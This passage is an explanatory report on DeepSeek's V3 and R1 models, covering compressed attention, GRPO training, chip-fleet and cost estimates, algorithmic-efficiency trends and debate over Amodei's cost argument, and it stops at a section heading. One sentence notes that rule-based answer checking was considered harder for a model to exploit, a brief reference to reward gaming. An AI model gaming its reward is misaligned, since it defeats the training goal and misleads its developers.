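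Multi-head latent attention compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers. V3 has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step. Each head would ordinarily need a key and a value of 128 numbers each, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores only 576, with 512 for the compressed content and 64 for the token's position.

Over all 61 layers, this comes to about 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes, even though Meta reduced the amount by letting several heads share keys and values. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, V3 would need about 9 gigabytes and Llama about 66, which is most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. A company serving V3 can therefore fit many more long conversations on the same hardware.

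In exchange, the chip does more arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated that V3's attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once a conversation reaches about 5,000 tokens. For Llama 3 70B, a smaller model from Meta, this happens at about 50,000 tokens.

DeepSeek introduced compressed attention with V2 in May 2024. In its tests at the time, models using the method did better than models that saved memory in other ways, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results. SemiAnalysis wrote that the method had taken a team several months to develop and that leading US laboratories had taken an interest in it.

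### How R1 learned to reason

The algorithm that reinforced R1-Zero's above-average answers is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each answer in a group, it calculates how far the reward, *r*, is above or below the group's average:

advantage = (r − average of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. It limits how much any single update can change the probability of an answer, and it penalises the model for moving too far from a reference version.

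GRPO needs less computing than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the more common method. PPO normally trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. Checking answers by rule also removed the need for a separate model to grade them, and DeepSeek's researchers considered such rules harder for a model to exploit.

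The quality of the base model matters because the algorithm learns only from differences within a group. If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. V3's base model already solved 15.6 percent of the AIME problems. If all problems were equally hard, a group of 16 answers would have about a 93 percent chance of including at least one correct answer. A model that succeeded only 1 percent of the time would produce a correct answer in about 15 percent of groups, so most of the computing would be wasted.

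Other evidence suggests that the base model mattered more than the algorithm. Mercer and colleagues described an experiment in which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology applied PPO to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model. Training on only 8,000 problems raised its score on MATH from 52.4 to 77.2 percent, and it too began to write longer solutions and check its own work. Mercer and colleagues also reported that researchers had tried similar approaches two years earlier with much worse results, presumably because the base models were weaker.

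V3's small number of active parameters and compressed attention made it cheap to run. They also lowered the cost of training R1 from V3, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate all the answers it learns from. Most of R1's total cost was the money DeepSeek had already spent training V3.

To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on readable examples and trained it further with reinforcement learning, then used it to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added 200,000 examples of other kinds and fine-tuned V3's base model on all of them. The cost of this step was negligible, since Epoch AI estimated that the examples contained about 6.4 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of 1 percent of the text used to pre-train V3.

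Reasoning examples from an R1-series model also improved DeepSeek's ordinary chat models. In a test on DeepSeek-V2.5, the company's previous model, they raised the score on a set of 500 MATH problems from 74.6 to 83.2. The average answer became about twice as long, so it took more computing to produce.

### Could larger laboratories do the same?

DeepSeek had developed most of these methods before the public noticed V3 and R1. Epoch AI concluded that the company had built up most of what made R1 successful during 2024, and that the hardest part was having a good, cheap and fast base model. Other companies were working on similar methods. Two days after R1 came out, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Doubao-1.5-pro, which also used a mixture-of-experts design.

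Analysts disagreed about whether DeepSeek was ahead of the best American laboratories. SemiAnalysis credited it with innovations those laboratories had not yet achieved. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in software efficiency, judging by the quality of their base models. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because the American companies keep their training methods and costs mostly secret.

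Any lead DeepSeek had was unlikely to last, because it published detailed descriptions of its methods and some of its software, including code for 8-bit arithmetic and for communication between experts. SemiAnalysis expected Western laboratories to copy any improvement almost immediately. A company with more chips could then use the same methods on a larger scale. With the GPU-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, it could train a model with about 11 times as much computing as V3.

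## What did it cost DeepSeek to be able to train V3 and R1?

DeepSeek could train V3 for $5.6 million because it already had the chips, the engineers and the results of earlier experiments. In January 2025, people arguing about what DeepSeek "cost" mixed up the cost of the training run, the cost of development and capital expenditure. The $5.6 million is the run cost, which DeepSeek disclosed and outside checks make plausible. DeepSeek has never disclosed the development cost, which for V3 was probably tens of millions of dollars. The best-known estimate of its capital expenditure on hardware is $1.6 billion.

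### The $1.6 billion estimate

SemiAnalysis published its estimate on 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's shares fell. It believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Hopper chips, spread over several sites. It was confident that they had spent more than $500 million on chips, and it put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Some early accounts of the analysis give $1.3 billion for the servers.

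The $1.6 billion also covers 10,000 older A100s, according to *DeepSeek: V3 development is said to have been much more expensive*, an article on the German technology site Heise that listed the whole supposed fleet. The last column below converts each type into H100 equivalents, using Nvidia's specified peak 16-bit speeds.

| Chip | Estimated number | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 H100s |
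| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 H100s |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 H100s |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 H100s |
| Total | 60,000 | 27,700 H100s |

Half of the chips are H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the US tightened its export rules in October 2023. The H800s and H100s supply more than 70 percent of the computing power.

Heise thought that Alexandr Wang might have confused the H100 with Hopper chips in general when he claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same mistake in interviews and then corrected it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he estimated that 50,000 Hopper chips would cost on the order of $1 billion, but he took the number of chips from SemiAnalysis and warned that it might be wrong.

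The dollar amounts differ partly because they cover different things. Amodei's $1 billion comes to $20,000 per chip. The $1.6 billion is about $27,000 per chip, but it covers complete servers and includes the A100s. The $500 million is a minimum.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek has never published a full count of its chips, but it has described its older cluster in detail. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include Liang, explains how DeepSeek and High-Flyer built the 10,000-chip A100 cluster in 2021. It had about 1,250 GPU servers and nearly 200 storage servers. The engineers chose A100s on ordinary PCIe cards over Nvidia's standard DGX servers and designed a simpler network that needed 122 switches instead of 1,320. By their account, the cluster cost half as much as a DGX cluster and did matrix arithmetic at about 83 percent of the speed.

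High-Flyer reportedly paid 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million, for the cluster. An and colleagues gave only relative prices, but they reported that it drew just over 3 megawatts, which would cost a little under $3 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The cluster was built for many kinds of machine learning, and the engineers later added faster links between chips to train language models. By 2024, DeepSeek was using it to train its models. The engineers wrote that their scheduling software could keep the cluster 99 percent busy. At that rate, 10,000 chips supply about 87 million GPU-hours a year, 31 times as many as the V3 run used, though these chips were slower than the ones used for V3. High-Flyer also used the cluster, and neither company has said how they divided it.

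DeepSeek has also acknowledged training V3 on 2,048 H800s and R1 on 512, which may have been among the 2,048. At $20,000 to $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost $41 million to $61 million. The hardware DeepSeek has acknowledged therefore cost about $200 million in total, even if SemiAnalysis's other estimates are wrong.

A more recent figure comes from a transcript, leaked in July 2026, of a talk Liang gave to investors that May. According to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), he said DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 "H" chips, presumably H100s, and that the leading American companies had about ten times as much. 虎嗅网, a Chinese business news site, cautioned that the transcript came from speech-recognition software, that its numbers might be wrong and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. 李 and 温 (2026) reported in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in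 DeepSeek had vouched for the transcript to the National Business Daily.

The 50,000 Hopper chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate varied widely in speed. Together they had the computing power of about 24,500 H100s, which is not far from Liang's figure of 20,000. The comparison is loose, since DeepSeek could have bought or retired many chips in the 16 months between the two figures. Still, if the transcript is accurate, SemiAnalysis's estimate was probably not far too high or too low.

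Liang also suggested in the talk that DeepSeek could get chips that the US had banned. He said competitors needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. That makes SemiAnalysis's claim about H100s easier to believe, although Liang did not say which chips he meant or when DeepSeek got them.

In *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, 华尔街见闻's collection of quotations from the same talk, Liang recalls that DeepSeek started with little money and few chips. This is hard to reconcile with a cluster of 10,000 A100s unless he was comparing DeepSeek with China's largest internet companies.

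### How far to trust the estimate

SemiAnalysis follows the chip trade closely, but the sources for its estimate are not public. Critics also found arithmetic errors in its table of costs, so the totals are less exact than they look.

Some of the chips may not have been in use when DeepSeek trained V3. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had many more H20s on order, and the 30,000 may include chips that had yet to arrive. Amodei noted that H20s are better at generating answers than at training. High-Flyer also used the fleet for trading, and DeepSeek used it to serve its models to the public.

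The estimate of $1.6 billion for servers is high for a company of High-Flyer's size, but not impossible. High-Flyer manages more than 70 billion yuan and makes a profit of about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) a year, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026). At that rate, the servers would take more than two years of profit, and High-Flyer may have earned less in the years when it was buying most of the chips. Liang was also rich enough to pledge 20 billion yuan of his own money when DeepSeek raised funds in 2026. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes him as saying earlier that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were.

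### How much of the hardware V3 used up

Even if the estimate is right, V3 should bear only the share of the hardware's working life that it used.

If DeepSeek keeps its chips for four years and the $944 million covers operating them for that time, the fleet costs about $2.5 billion and supplies about 2.1 billion GPU-hours, or $1.21 per GPU-hour. At that rate, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $3.4 million, less than DeepSeek reported. The true figure would be higher, because an H800 costs more than the average chip in the fleet and no fleet is busy all the time. If the chips sat idle half the time, the cost would double to $2.42 per GPU-hour, and V3 would cost $6.7 million. SemiAnalysis's multibillion-dollar estimate is therefore consistent with DeepSeek's $2 per GPU-hour.

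But a company that wanted to repeat the two-month run on its own hardware would have to buy the chips outright, for at least $41 million, and then find other uses for them. It could rent instead, though An and colleagues warned that renting for about two years can cost as much as buying the whole cluster. At $2 per GPU-hour, two years of renting comes to $35,000 per chip.

### What it cost to develop V3

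The experiments DeepSeek has described were individually cheap. To test 8-bit arithmetic, for example, it trained a model the size of V2 on about a trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 21 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-operations rule, or 4 percent of V3's pre-training compute, worth about $200,000. A dozen such trials would have cost less than half as much as the final run. The total cost depends on how many experiments DeepSeek ran, which it has not disclosed.

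Laboratories usually test ideas in a thousand or more small runs before a large one. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, made an early guess that V3's pre-training experiments had probably used two to four times as much computing as DeepSeek reported for the model. That computing would be worth $11 million to $22 million.

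Post-training also takes a lot of trial and error. Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the recipe for its Tülu 3 model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a later Ai2 model, describes testing four learning rates (settings for how far each step adjusts the parameters), each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That comes to about 37,000 GPU-hours for a single choice, while DeepSeek counted 5,000 for all of V3's post-training. *Olmo 3* reports how long the work took because its developers thought a single dollar figure like V3's gave a poor picture of the resources a model needs.

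Nvidia's staff also helped DeepSeek make training more efficient, according to a letter by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) that draws on Nvidia's internal records. Neither of DeepSeek's figures includes that work. The records repeat the 2.788 million GPU-hours, but in the same words as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so they don't independently confirm the number.

### What other companies spend on final runs

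Other companies' accounts offer another way to estimate V3's development cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, compares the cost of final runs with a company's total spending on computing for research and development.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
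| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They did not disclose what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the operations that each released model needed:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

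They assumed that the chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of their peak in pre-training and cost between $1.50 and $3 per GPU-hour. They drew values from these ranges 50,000 times to see how much the answer varied. They matched each period's spending with the models that came out one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release.

The method can be tested on V3 because DeepSeek published the model's GPU-hours. Using the ends of the two ranges, V3's pre-training would have cost between $2.6 million and $12 million. DeepSeek's figure of $5.3 million falls within that range, but the range is wide.

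The share for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from other companies and leaves out research on its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12 percent.

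The OpenAI figure is based on financial documents that investors saw in September 2024 and journalists later reported on. They showed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. It estimated that the final training runs cost about $500 million, mostly for GPT-4.5, a large model released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the prices it assumed, that run would have cost between $130 million and almost $1.2 billion.

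If V3's final run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at these companies, its $5.6 million cost would imply a total research computing cost of about $25 million (at MiniMax's share), $45 million (at Z.ai's) or $58 million (at OpenAI's). DeepSeek had enough hardware for this. At $2 per GPU-hour, the range is 12 million to 29 million GPU-hours. The 2,048 H800s alone could supply 18 million a year, and DeepSeek also had the A100s.

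This is only a rough guide, because the shares cover everything a company did in a year, including failed projects and research for future models, rather than the work on any one model. For GPT-4 alone, estimates by Cottier and colleagues imply that the final training run made up about 44 percent of the hardware cost of development. At that share, developing V3 would have taken less than $13 million of computing. But V3 also relied on methods that DeepSeek had worked out for V2, and how much of V2's cost to count is a matter of judgement.

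Staff are an additional cost. Lambert counts 139 technical authors on V3's report, and SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's whole workforce at about 150. The company has reportedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. DeepSeek has not published its wage bill. At MiniMax and Z.ai, staff cost between a third and two-fifths as much as research computing, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. If the proportion were the same at DeepSeek, including staff would raise the range for V3 to between $33 million and $81 million.

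### Which comparisons are like for like

A fair comparison uses the same kind of cost on both sides.

| What is compared | DeepSeek | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | V3: $5.6 million | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: a few tens of millions; GPT-4: $79 million; Llama 3.1 405B: $170 million |
| Buying the chips for one run | V3: $41–61 million | GPT-4: $800 million |
| All computing in one year | About $640 million, from SemiAnalysis's estimate | OpenAI (2024): $6.8 billion; Anthropic (2025): $6.8 billion |

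The final runs are the easiest to compare. Amodei gave the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other two are Stanford HAI's estimates at rental prices. V3 was clearly cheaper than all three, by a factor of between 4 and 30. The comparison in the second row is rougher, because the estimate for GPT-4 includes servers and networking and the one for V3 covers only chips.

The yearly figure for DeepSeek is SemiAnalysis's $2.5 billion spread over four years. This makes it comparable with OpenAI's spending, because OpenAI rented its computing in 2024 and the rent covered the cost of the hardware. Both American figures, like DeepSeek's, include the computing used to serve customers.

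Many comparisons in January 2025 used figures from different rows. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend each year makes DeepSeek look about a thousand times more efficient than OpenAI, while comparing DeepSeek's $1.6 billion of servers with the $79 million cost of GPT-4's training run makes DeepSeek look extravagant.

Amodei was right that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. But his claim that its total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories holds only for some of them. By SemiAnalysis's figures, DeepSeek spent about a tenth as much on computing per year as OpenAI did in 2024. Its spending was much closer to Anthropic's, which was $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and has roughly quadrupled each year since.

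## Was V3 cheaper than the trend predicted?

Training a model of a given quality takes less computing, and so less money, every year. A company that matches its rivals some months late should therefore pay less than they did, even if its engineers do nothing remarkable. In January 2025 Amodei argued that V3 was an example of this, and that it cost no less than the trend predicted. Whether he was right depends mostly on how fast costs were falling and which American model V3 matched.

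### How fast the cost of a capability falls

To measure the fall, researchers usually count computing rather than dollars. If this year's best methods need a third of the computing that last year's needed for the same result, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Better architectures, training algorithms and training text all contribute to this.

Early estimates of efficiency gains were modest. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, reports that the computing needed to classify images at a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computing language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. This became the standard figure, but the paper's data ended in 2023 and covered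 only pre-training.

Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary a great deal. One method is to pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less computing than any earlier model, and fit a line through those models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, did this for models from 2023 to 2025. It estimated that the computing needed fell 16-fold a year at the median capability level and almost 60-fold in a weighted average. Each line runs through only a few models, so one odd model can distort it, and at one level the estimated fall was 30,000-fold a year.

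Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of its training computing, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures how good the developer's methods are. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with log F lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means using about a sixth of the computing (e^1.77 ≈ 6). This estimate is uncertain because k comes from only twelve Llama models. Using the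 Llama 2 family alone, the computing needed falls fourfold a year, while using the Llama 3.1 family alone, it falls 20-fold.

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. Including their error margins, the estimates he collected ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess was tenfold, though he said it might change from day to day.

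The most recent estimate is much lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) produced it in October 2026 by pooling four estimates, but the paper is mainly about the computing needed to run a model, not to train it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also studied running costs. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributed only about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

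| Source | Yearly fall in computing | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Mostly pre-training |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Catching up with earlier models |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | Mainly running models |

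The ranges differ in kind, and the figures for MIRI and Epoch AI are overall judgements that go beyond any one calculation. Other recent publications show the same spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives three- to 60-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a sixfold estimate but uses threefold in its own projection, to be conservative.

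The estimates disagree partly because they count different models. MIRI included models that learned from the output of stronger ones, which makes catching up faster, while Ho and colleagues left these out of their main estimate where they could identify them. There may also be no single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models with and without various improvements. Most helped only a little. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text together accounted for 88 percent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more when a developer uses more computing, so the measured rate depends on the size of the models and on which older model is the starting point. The experiments were tiny, however, and Epoch AI pointed out that the researchers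 had to extrapolate over five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of large models.

### Amodei's calculation

Amodei illustrated the scaling laws with made-up numbers, in which a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. If a new method doubled efficiency, a company could train the 40 percent model for $5 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds such methods, and that many multiply efficiency by only about 1.2, some by 2 and occasionally one by 10. His team estimated in 2020 that these improvements together multiplied efficiency by 1.68 a year, and in 2025 he guessed that the figure was about 4.

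He applied this to V3 as follows:

1. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, for "a few $10M's".
2. With costs falling fourfold a year, an equally good model should now cost a third or a quarter as much.
3. V3 was weaker than Sonnet and GPT-4o by about a factor of two on the scaling curve. This does not mean it was half as good. It means that the methods behind the American models could have produced a model like V3 with about half the computing.
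4. Four times two is eight, so it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier.

Amodei concluded that V3 was on trend at best and probably not even that. He praised DeepSeek's engineering but called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". For comparison, he noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than GPT-4 and came out 15 months later at about a tenth of the price.

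Amodei had a stake in the answer. He leads one of DeepSeek's competitors, and he wrote the essay to argue that the US should keep restricting exports of AI chips to China. That case would have looked weaker if DeepSeek had shown that chips mattered less than people thought. He declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, and he based his view of V3's quality partly on tests that Anthropic had not published. His fourfold rate is easier for outsiders to check. It is lower than most newer estimates for training, and a higher rate would have made V3 look even less remarkable.

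The dates in the essay don't quite support an eightfold discount. Amodei wrote that V3 was trained in November and December 2024 and was close to American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over seven to ten months. Doubling this for V3's lower quality gives an expected discount of between 4.5 and 6.3. V3 was therefore cheaper than the trend predicted if Sonnet cost more than about $25 million to $35 million. "A few $10M's" could easily mean more than that, so Amodei's verdict is more confident than his public figures justify.

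### A worked example

Suppose the American model cost $30 million and DeepSeek matched it nine months later. If costs fall by a factor of r each year, the expected cost is:

$30 million ÷ r^(9/12)

The last column of the table halves the result, for a model that is weaker by a factor of two.

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected cost if V3 was as good | Expected cost if V3 was weaker by a factor of two |
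|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $15.1 million | $7.5 million |
| 3-fold | $13.2 million | $6.6 million |
| 4-fold | $10.6 million | $5.3 million |
| 6-fold | $7.8 million | $3.9 million |
| 10-fold | $5.3 million | $2.7 million |
| 20-fold | $3.2 million | $1.6 million |

DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for V3. If V3 was as good as the American model, it cost a little over half of what the trend predicted at Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, and roughly what the trend predicted at tenfold. If it was weaker by a factor of two, it was on trend at fourfold and cost twice as much as predicted at tenfold. V3 would be exactly on trend at 9.4-fold a year if the models were equally good and at 3.7-fold if V3 was weaker. Both rates are well within the range of recent estimates.

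The assumed $30 million matters just as much. If V3 is weaker by a factor of two, a rate of 2.2-fold a year would explain its cost relative to a $20 million model, but a $50 million model would require a rate of 7.4-fold.

Ho and colleagues' scale gives a rough idea of how much the choice of American model matters. It puts GPT-4o at 1.77, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and the October version at 1.97. With their average value of k, the June Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o was equivalent to using 1.3 times as much computing, and the October Sonnet's to using 3.3 times as much. If V3 was level with GPT-4o, the Sonnets led V3 by the same amounts, and Amodei's factor of two lies between them. He did not say which Sonnet he was comparing with V3. SemiAnalysis agreed that V3 beat GPT-4o, but noted that GPT-4o dated from May 2024, which it considered a very long time ago in this field.

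Better chips can also reduce the cost in dollars. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year. This probably makes little difference here, because V3's H800s are from the same generation as the H100s American companies were using in 2024.

### The case that V3 beat the trend

V3 looks far more impressive next to Llama 3.1 405B. It came out only five months later, was at least as good on most tests and took one-eleventh as many GPU-hours. If training costs fall fourfold a year, they should fall by a factor of only 1.8 in five months. Even at MIRI's rate of 60-fold a year, the factor would be 5.5.

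But Llama was easy to beat on efficiency. A reader commenting on MIRI's analysis argued that Meta was widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and that the same was true of xAI's Grok 3. The reader suggested measuring how fast others catch up with those models separately from how fast they catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When MIRI left out both models, its weighted average fell from almost 60-fold to 44-fold a year, while the median stayed at 16-fold.

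Other open-weight models make a fairer comparison, and V3 still does well. Llama 3 70B came out eight months before V3 and took about twice as much computing. That saving alone matches the 2024 trend, and V3 was also much better than Llama 3 70B. If the computing needed for a given quality falls tenfold a year, V3's better quality would have to be worth another factor of 2.3 in computing to match the trend. Epoch AI attributed the gap to algorithmic progress, since Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's architectural improvements, and thought DeepSeek might also have used better data. Qwen2.5 72B, which Alibaba released only three months before V3, also took about twice as much computing as V3, whereas a fourfold yearly improvement should save less than a third in three months.

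V3 was ahead of the usual trend among models whose training compute is public. It was probably close to the trend among closed American models, but their developers have not disclosed enough to be sure.

DeepSeek's record as a whole is less striking. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models by the computing used to train them and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. After allowing for this, the paper estimates that DeepSeek used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 60 times for Microsoft. These are averages over each company's models, and efficiency varied enormously among models from the same company, so the result is weak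 evidence about V3 itself. But it gives no sign that DeepSeek had a general advantage over other large developers.

DeepSeek deserves credit for being the first to show the expected savings publicly, though American companies may have had equally efficient methods in private. SemiAnalysis considered DeepSeek unique in reaching this combination of cost and capability first, and Amodei also called it the first to demonstrate the savings.

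SemiAnalysis expected costs to fall another fivefold by the end of 2025, and later models suggest this was realistic. MIRI compared Qwen2.5 72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba released seven and a half months later. The newer model took about a tenth as much computing to train and scored higher. But it was a reasoning model, and its answers were so long that it cost more to run.

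### How far behind was DeepSeek?

The six-month lag that Epoch AI estimated is consistent with Amodei's factor of two. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, it doubles in six months. At threefold a year, the same lag corresponds to a factor of 1.7, and at tenfold, a factor of 3.2.

The two judgements use different comparisons, though. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's methods with the best American methods at the time, while Amodei compared V3 with models that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained months before. A developer that is six months behind in efficiency can still train a model more cheaply than its rivals trained theirs nine months earlier, so V3 could be cheaper than the older American models without DeepSeek being ahead of their developers.

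### Why R1 caught up so quickly

A steady yearly fall in costs does not explain R1. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and R1 matched it on many tests four months later. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of only 1.6 in four months.

Amodei argued that small sums still bought large gains in reasoning training because it was new. He wrote that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for a huge improvement, and that all companies were still spending little on this stage. For the moment, he thought, any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model. He guessed that turning V3 into R1 had been very cheap, and DeepSeek later disclosed a cost of $294,000, which fits his guess well.

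Other evidence supports him. Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a month before R1. SemiAnalysis reported that it was cheaper to use than R1 and beat it on the only three benchmarks for which Google had given results. Epoch AI estimated that the first reasoning models brought a gain on some science and mathematics tests equivalent to using roughly ten times as much training compute. A company that adopted the reasoning method in late 2024 could get much of that gain at once.

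Some readers thought Amodei undersold DeepSeek's research. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one objected that he never mentions R1-Zero, which the reader considered arguably DeepSeek's most important result. The reader also asked whether the large labs had already known that R1-Zero's training method would work.

Amodei expected the easy gains to run out soon, because companies were already working to raise spending on reasoning training to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. SemiAnalysis likewise predicted that followers would take longer to match each new reasoning model as the leaders learned to scale up the method.

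## Is it cheaper to catch up than to lead?

A developer that reaches a capability after someone else has shown it usually pays less than the leader did. Some of the saving comes from waiting, because methods and chips improve for everyone. The rest comes from using what the leader has discovered or made. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1, and people have argued ever since about how much of OpenAI's work DeepSeek used.

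Experiments take up most of a laboratory's research computing, and they are the cost a follower has the best chance of avoiding. As Denain and Wu point out, a company at the frontier has to spend heavily to learn which of many plausible directions work at scale. A company some way behind can see which ones succeeded.

### Learning from the leader's results

A follower knows from the leader's work that a result is possible, so it is less likely to spend years on something that cannot be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile and says that once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others put a lot of effort into repeating it.

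AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example. A small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the program's design came close to matching it within seven months. Training the copy took 64 older Nvidia chips four weeks, which Epoch AI estimates was about half the computing AlphaFold 2 needed. But the copy scored 80.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 for the original. The academics also had to work out the details and pay for their own full training run.

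Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training o1 took ten times as much, but it calls the o1 figure speculative. It had also heard that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, the richest laboratories copy new methods at least as quickly as the poorer ones.

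A follower can save on research by using published methods. DeepSeek, for example, did not have to invent mixture-of-experts or multi-token prediction. It still had to test them on its own models, because a method that works in one design can fail in another, and pay for the final training run.

By hiring researchers from its rivals, a company can learn what they have not published, including which experiments failed. This can save it from repeating those failures, but it still needs data, chips and a training run, and it has to pay the recruits. Epoch AI doubts that hiring favours followers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Some researchers leave rich laboratories for poorer ones, such as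 the French developer Mistral AI, but others move the other way.

### Starting from someone else's model

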